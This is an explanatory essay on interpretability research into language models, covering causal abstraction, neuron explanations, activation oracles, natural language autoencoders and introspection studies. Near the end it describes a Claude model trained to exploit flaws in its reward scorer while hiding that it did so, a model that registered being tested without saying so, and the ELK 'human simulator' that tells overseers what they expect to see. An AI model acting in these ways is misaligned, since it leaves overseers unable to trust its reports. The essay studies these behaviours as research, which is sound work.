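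When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses parallel paths. One estimates the answer. Another works out the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

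The two methods should lead to different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry will answer 85, but she won't make this mistake with 31 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. A poor estimate of the size could make either answer too high or too low. A user who believes Claude's explanation will therefore look for Claude's mistakes in the wrong sums.

The researchers' own expectations can also be wrong. Claude wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" in the first line with "rabbit" in the second. Because the model produces one word at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected it to write most of the second line before finding a rhyme. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the line began. Suppressing these features changed how the line ended.

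Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in these, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the replacement model missed the features. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. Anthropic says in its summary of the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, that it doesn't understand how models do most of what they do.

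### Swapping a step

A short description of a network may match only its inputs and outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Their term for a stronger match is explanatory faithfulness, which is closer to emulation because each stage of the explanation must also match what the network computes at that stage. Atticus Geiger and his colleagues have developed a theory of how to test for this stronger match, called causal abstraction.

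Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before it adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, her description computes 1 + 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6. Given 4, 5 and 7, it computes 4 + 5 = 9, then 9 + 7 = 16. She runs her description on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replaces the intermediate sum, 3, with the 9 from the other calculation. It outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

Then she makes the same swap in the network. She records the activity of the part she thinks holds the intermediate sum while the network works on 4, 5 and 7, and inserts that activity while the network works on 1, 2 and 3. If she is right, the network will also output 12. If the part instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the network will output 1 + 12 = 13. She repeats the test with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network and the description agree.

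Lindsey and colleagues made a similar swap in Claude. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers thought it had first worked out that the state was Texas, so they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap shouldn't have produced the capital of California. They also found a shortcut that links Dallas directly to Austin, so the two-step description is true but incomplete.

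Swaps can also lead researchers to reject a correct description. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain several groups of components that do exactly the same job, and that when researchers switch off one part, others may take over. A researcher who changes only one copy may therefore see no effect.

### Can too many descriptions pass?

In 2025 several researchers objected that descriptions can pass this test too easily. Maxime Méloux and his colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate description. They found that different parts of the same network could reproduce its behaviour, that researchers could interpret the same part in several ways, and that several algorithms passed the causal test.

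Denis Sutter and his colleagues made a more general objection. To swap a step, a researcher needs a mapping from activity in the network to values in her description. They proved that if this mapping can be as complicated as she likes, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also tested language models with random parameters on continuing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do this, but with a complicated enough mapping, an algorithm for the task still passed every swap, presumably because the mapping had learned the task instead.

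Searle raised a version of this problem in philosophy when he argued that if computation only requires finding some mapping, then the wall behind him was running a word processor.

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers already use linear ones, which compute each value as a weighted sum of the network's activity and so can do little of the task themselves. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't require linear mappings, and that a network might store some of its information in a more complicated form. Researchers may miss that information if they rule out complicated mappings, but allowing them may lead researchers to find steps that aren't there.

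Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued, also in 2025, that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach questions about what a network computes. A researcher could, for example, fit the mapping to some inputs and test it on very different ones. This test would expose many mappings that only encode the right answers, though perhaps not one that had learned the whole task.

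There may also be more than one correct description of a network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a description may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, think each network has a unique underlying explanation, which is what it actually computes over its learned representations. Even if they are right, people will usually need a shorter version, and there may be more than one way to shorten it.

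Having several descriptions of a network is a problem only when they disagree about what would happen after a change that nobody has tried. Physicists, for example, can describe a gas by its temperature or by the average energy of its particles without contradicting themselves. Sutter and colleagues' result is a good reason not to accept a description just because it passes a set of swaps. It gives less reason to doubt the account of modular addition, where the mapping consists of a few sines and cosines and the formulas can replace most of the neurons.

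### The reach of these methods in 2026

Researchers still understand only small parts of language models in detail. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes recent work by Feucht and colleagues on how Llama-3.1-8B adds. The model uses the same decimal addition for months, weekdays and hours as it does for ordinary sums. A person asked which month comes six months after August might instead count round a circle of twelve months, and the small networks that add on circles suggested that a language model might do the same. In Llama, 28 neurons in a single layer do the addition, out of roughly 459,000 such neurons in the whole model.

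Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4. Mistral releases the larger model's parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can examine it too, but nobody appears to have published anything close to a full account of how a model of that size works. Nanda and colleagues had already warned that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that their measures of progress applied only to one small task. In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to more limited methods that help with particular problems.

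Better tools may extend this reach, but the whole project assumes that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. There is some reason to believe it, since a network that only stored its training examples could not do well on new ones. One that does well must have found some regularity, which allows a shorter description, but that description may still be far too long for a person to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that networks sometimes rely on memorised answers or on collections of unreliable shortcuts, and an accurate description of those might be little more than a list.

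### Emulation, theory or analogy?

Someone who adds 5 and 4 by turning a dial is emulating the small network's rotations, because her steps correspond to its steps at that level, but she isn't emulating its 512 neurons. She could also learn a good deal about such networks without running any steps. She can use the Pizza formula to predict that numbers on opposite sides of the circle will cause trouble, just as she can use the odd-even rule to predict which way the last gear turns.

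The names "Clock" and "Pizza" are analogies, and they mostly help people remember and picture a method that researchers discovered by other means. An analogy can also help researchers decide where to look. Jonas and Kording thought that knowing about adders would have helped them analyse the chip. Similarly, a researcher who knows about addition on circles might search for circles in a language model, though she might find something else, as Llama's decimal addition shows.

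Researchers have gained mostly theory about Claude, along with a few short processes that a person can run. Anyone can estimate the size of 36 + 59, work out its last digit and combine the two, or go from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. But each diagram that Lindsey and colleagues draw applies to one prompt, and they have to trace the features again for a new one, so nobody can use these diagrams to run the model on a question of their choice.

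This kind of knowledge also helps researchers control a model and explain its answers more than it helps them predict its ordinary answers. Researchers who have found the features for Texas can make the model output "Sacramento" and explain why it output "Austin", but anyone who knows the capital of Texas could already have predicted "Austin".

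## Can another AI system do the emulating for people?

Tracing how a model answers a single prompt takes researchers a lot of work, so some have given the task to other AI systems. These can examine far more of a network than a person can and describe the results in plain language.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed an early version of this approach at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. They tested each explanation by checking whether a model could use it to imitate the neuron. The Decoder outlines the three steps:

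1. GPT-4 receives passages of text marked with the neuron's activity at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then receives text without these marks. Using only the description, it predicts the neuron's activity at each token.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activity and score the description.

Suppose the text is "Trains from Tokyo to Kyoto", and GPT-4 uses three different descriptions to predict the neuron's activity on a scale from 0 to 10.

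| Token | Real activity | Predicted from "city names" | Predicted from "capital cities" | Predicted from "capitalised words" |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Trains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| from | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| to | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kyoto | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Score | | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The score here is the correlation between the real activity a and the simulated activity s, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

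score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

The score for "city names" is 80 / √(62 × 120) ≈ 0.93. But "places in Japan" would also score 0.93, because it leads to the same predictions for these five tokens. To tell the two descriptions apart, researchers need a text that mentions Paris.

OpenAI calls the second step simulation, but GPT-4 doesn't repeat the calculation that produces the neuron's activity. It only has to arrive at similar numbers, so a high score shows that its outputs match the neuron's on the same text, not that it emulates the neuron's steps. In its summary of the work, OpenAI acknowledges that the explanations leave out the mechanism behind a neuron's activity and the neuron's effects on the rest of the network, and that even a high-scoring explanation may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

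In the original results, just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8. Most descriptions scored poorly, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues showed that a high score could also mislead. They examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had supposedly explained best. When a description implied that one of these neurons would be active, it was right only 64% of the time. They also intervened on the neurons and found that the neurons had little or no causal role in representing the concepts described.

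Researchers later used the same kind of test to label features, such as the ones for Texas in Claude. More recently, several groups have trained models to describe a network's internal state in words. These models receive the state itself as input, rather than being shown where a neuron was active.

### Turning an internal state into English

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained versions of four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. A researcher can insert an activation into a trained model's prompt and ask, for instance, what language the text was in.

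An oracle can give the right answer without revealing anything about how the model works. An activation may contain enough information for the oracle to reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, as anyone reading the text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this problem along with vague and invented answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, models can pass the standard tests of describing internal states without any access to those states.

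Oracles also need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. They made two copies of the model they wanted to explain. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short passages of English. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the English and tries to recover the activation. The researchers trained the two together to bring the recovered activation as close as possible to the original, and measured their success by

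variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / squared error of always guessing the average activation)

This reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, so the pair's error was 20% to 40% of the error from guessing the average.

An explanation can score well on this measure without being true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbalizer wrote garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. Shuffling the points in an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the pair were probably not relying on a hidden code.

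The researchers also tested whether the explanations were connected to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read the line ending in "grab it", the explanation included "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its related words throughout the explanation, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Then they added the difference between the two to the model's state. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the model's most common endings.

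But many specific claims in the explanations are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for their themes and confirming any conclusion by another method.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the problem lies in the training goal. The text only has to let the reconstructor identify the activation, and a false description can do that as well as a true one. If two friends always call Tom "the plumber", the phrase identifies him even if he is an electrician. Similarly, the name of the wrong Korean source still points to an activation about Korean history.

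*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this argument. A model compared the true account of an activation with other accounts. It scored the true account higher in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. But when the alternative was a fluent version of the same account with one, two or four false claims, the model scored the true account higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

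More training may not help. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that as training continues, explanations become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen proposes training the system on the whole range of activations that fit an explanation instead of a single one, which kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

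### The part of a model that can reach words

Even an honest explanation could leave out whatever a model can't put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studied which of Claude's internal representations it can express. For each token in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in its activations that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes Claude more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They call the combinations of a few of these directions the J-space, after the Jacobian matrix used to calculate the directions.

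In one experiment, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was strongly active just before the model answered "Soccer". When the team replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variation. Yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside.

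The same small part matters when the model has to take a step it doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it first has to arrive at "spider". When the team swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions like this, swapping the J-space part of the unwritten step changed the answer as expected on 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the team also held the J-space part fixed.

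Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a summary of the research, Anthropic says Claude can still speak fluently and recall simple facts without its J-space, but loses its more complex abilities.

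A model's account of itself is therefore likely to be most useful for steps like "spider" and least useful for the routine processing that makes up most of its work. This may be why Claude gave a false account of how it adds numbers, though the team didn't test that case. Their method is also approximate and mostly limited to concepts with single-token names.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small share of the information in the human brain becomes available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

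### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A language model runs its own steps each time it produces a token. Another model that has learned from its behaviour has the same evidence but runs different steps. Comparing the two models therefore directly tests whether running a process helps in understanding it.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on 30,000 questions about what the models themselves would do. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its output would be if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

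| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude's answers to change how it behaved, without asking it anything about itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

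Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by self-simulation. To predict the second character of its response, for example, it would internally work out what it would write and then identify the character, before producing any text. This would be reuse in Hurley's sense, because the mechanism that normally produces the answer would also predict it. The researchers didn't look inside the models to check, but the idea fits some of the models' failures. The models couldn't predict the length of their responses or the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they can't run through a whole story before giving a one-word answer.

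Self-simulation doesn't explain every failure. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better, with 76.5% accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested an explaining model on a target model's internal workings as well as its answers. In one task, the target model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a sentence about Rome. The explaining model had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. In another task, it had to predict how the target model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if they removed a hint.

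| Explaining model | Replaced activity: fully correct | Removed hint: fully correct |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The last row counts heavily against the claim that running a process is enough to understand it. Without training, Qwen gave almost no correct answers about the process, even though it was running that exact process. Binder and colleagues likewise found that untrained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would.

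Other models can also share the advantage of self-explanation. When Li and colleagues asked models to describe features in Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as the target, with ratings of 77.0 and 76.2 out of 100, while Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a mapping to align its activations with the smaller model's.

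*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that results of this kind don't show that models introspect, because a model can use its own activations directly, while another model must first learn to translate them. Similarly, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model can predict it only because the two learned from different data or in different ways.

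These are good reasons not to call the advantage self-knowledge, but they count less against the idea that emulation helps. Simulationists think people understand each other because their minds are alike, and the Llama models' similar scores are what we would expect if the same were true of language models. But a model may only need the right format for reading a feature to describe it, without running any of the steps that use it.

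More recent studies have found no advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another study in which models judged their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their outputs are) no better than that of other models. Running the process seems to help with some short predictions once a model has had suitable training, but nobody can yet say in advance which ones.

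### A translator, or a guess at what people would believe?

A person who relies on another system's explanations also has to know what those explanations describe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that predicts what cameras will show and chooses actions that should lead to good results. Suppose the system guards a diamond. Some actions might leave the diamond in place, while others might let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The two outcomes look the same on screen, but the system may represent the difference internally.

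Its owners could train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One kind of reporter translates what the system represents, and would answer that the diamond is gone. Another predicts what a person watching the screen would believe, and would answer that the diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* calls these the direct translator and the human simulator. Both give the same answer whenever people can tell what has happened, so rewarding correct answers in those cases can't favor one over the other. The human simulator may be very good at emulation, but it emulates the person asking the question instead of the system.

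The centre argues that a human simulator could get around one obvious remedy, which is to reward reporters whose answers change with the system's internal state. The simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose between different stories that fit what the cameras show.

An oracle that reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that is similar to a human simulator, because it gives the conclusion a reader would draw from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that their explanations contain more than that. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from documents about an invented Oxford study. AI agents that used the explanations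 could find the root of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data, and some of the explanations even named the study, which a reader would not guess from an omelette recipe. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it may have supplied some of this knowledge instead of finding it in the activation.

How much a person gains from an explanation depends on what she can do with it. If someone tells her that a neuron responds to city names, she can take GPT-4's place and predict the neuron's activity herself. An explanation can also direct her to evidence she can check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the verbalizer's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led researchers to suspect the training data, where they found foreign prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated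 replies, which they could confirm without trusting the verbalizer.

A claim about what a model believes is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had a verbalizer explanation that mentioned a test, and in seven of those ten the model never raised the suspicion in its own output. The rate usually fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the internal state registered only artificial wording or the format of a standard test. Someone who reads "this is a safety evaluation context" has to decide whether to believe it, and can infer little from the verbalizer's record on Korean history about how reliable it is here.
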